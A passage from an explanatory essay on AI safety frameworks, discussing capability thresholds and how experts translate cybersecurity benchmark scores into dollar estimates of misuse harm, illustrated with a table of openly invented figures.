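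The frameworks also contain thresholds that don't use rates. Anthropic's is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, and Google has a similar one for any of its teams working on AI capabilities. These thresholds compare a model with a known group of people, and the only ratio they use is one of costs. Their weakness is that progress could become dangerously fast before AI can replace everyone in the group.

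A company worried that safeguards will arrive too late could directly measure the time between an early warning sign and the dangerous ability itself. Suppose successive models used to take a year to go from completing an attack with hints to completing it alone, and now take four months. A company that needs six months to build and test a new safeguard would then have to slow down model development or start work on the safeguard earlier.

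### From benchmark scores to estimated harm

A few researchers have tried to fill the gap between test scores and consequences by asking experts. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a pilot with Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks. Experts used information about the tasks to estimate probabilities in a scenario of real harm. A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), built nine models of cyberattacks. For each model, experts, or language models standing in for them, used benchmark scores to estimate how AI would change the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, their chance of success and the damage. The researchers then repeatedly drew random values from these estimates to get a range of outcomes.

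The invented figures below show how such a model works. The harm is the product of the four factors.

| | Without AI | With AI, low estimate | With AI, central estimate | With AI, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 110 | 150 | 250 |
| Attacks per group each year | 10 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 2.5% | 4% | 8% |
| Damage per success | \$1 million | \$1 million | \$1.2 million | \$1.5 million |
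| Expected harm per year | \$20 million | \$27.5 million | \$86.4 million | \$600 million |

In the central estimate, no factor more than doubles, but expected harm more than quadruples because the factors are multiplied together. Errors in the factors multiply too. AI adds \$66 million in harm in the central case, but the figure could be as low as \$7.5 million if the experts overestimate every factor, or as high as \$580 million if they underestimate every factor. If their errors are independent, some will cancel out and the likely range will be narrower. But experts' errors are often shared. For example, experts who overestimate how much a benchmark resembles real attacks will probably overestimate several factors.

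Results on a dollar scale can be compared with the cost of a safeguard, which levels don't allow. A safeguard that costs \$5 million a year and removes most of the added harm would be worth buying even in the low case. One that costs \$50 million would be worth buying in the central case but not in the low one, so it would be worth narrowing the estimates first. The chance of success is the estimate to work on, because the table shows that moving it alone from its central to its high value doubles the expected harm, and evaluators can investigate it by attacking defended test networks.

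The weak point is the link between the benchmark and the first expert estimate. A mapping only covers scores that the experts considered, and Mythos Preview already essentially saturates Cybench, according to Epoch AI. A mapping from Cybench would therefore give almost the same estimate of harm for Mythos Preview and any stronger model, including one that can take over a hardened network for \$168. To keep the estimates useful, experts would have to repeat the exercise with harder tests about as often as companies release new models.
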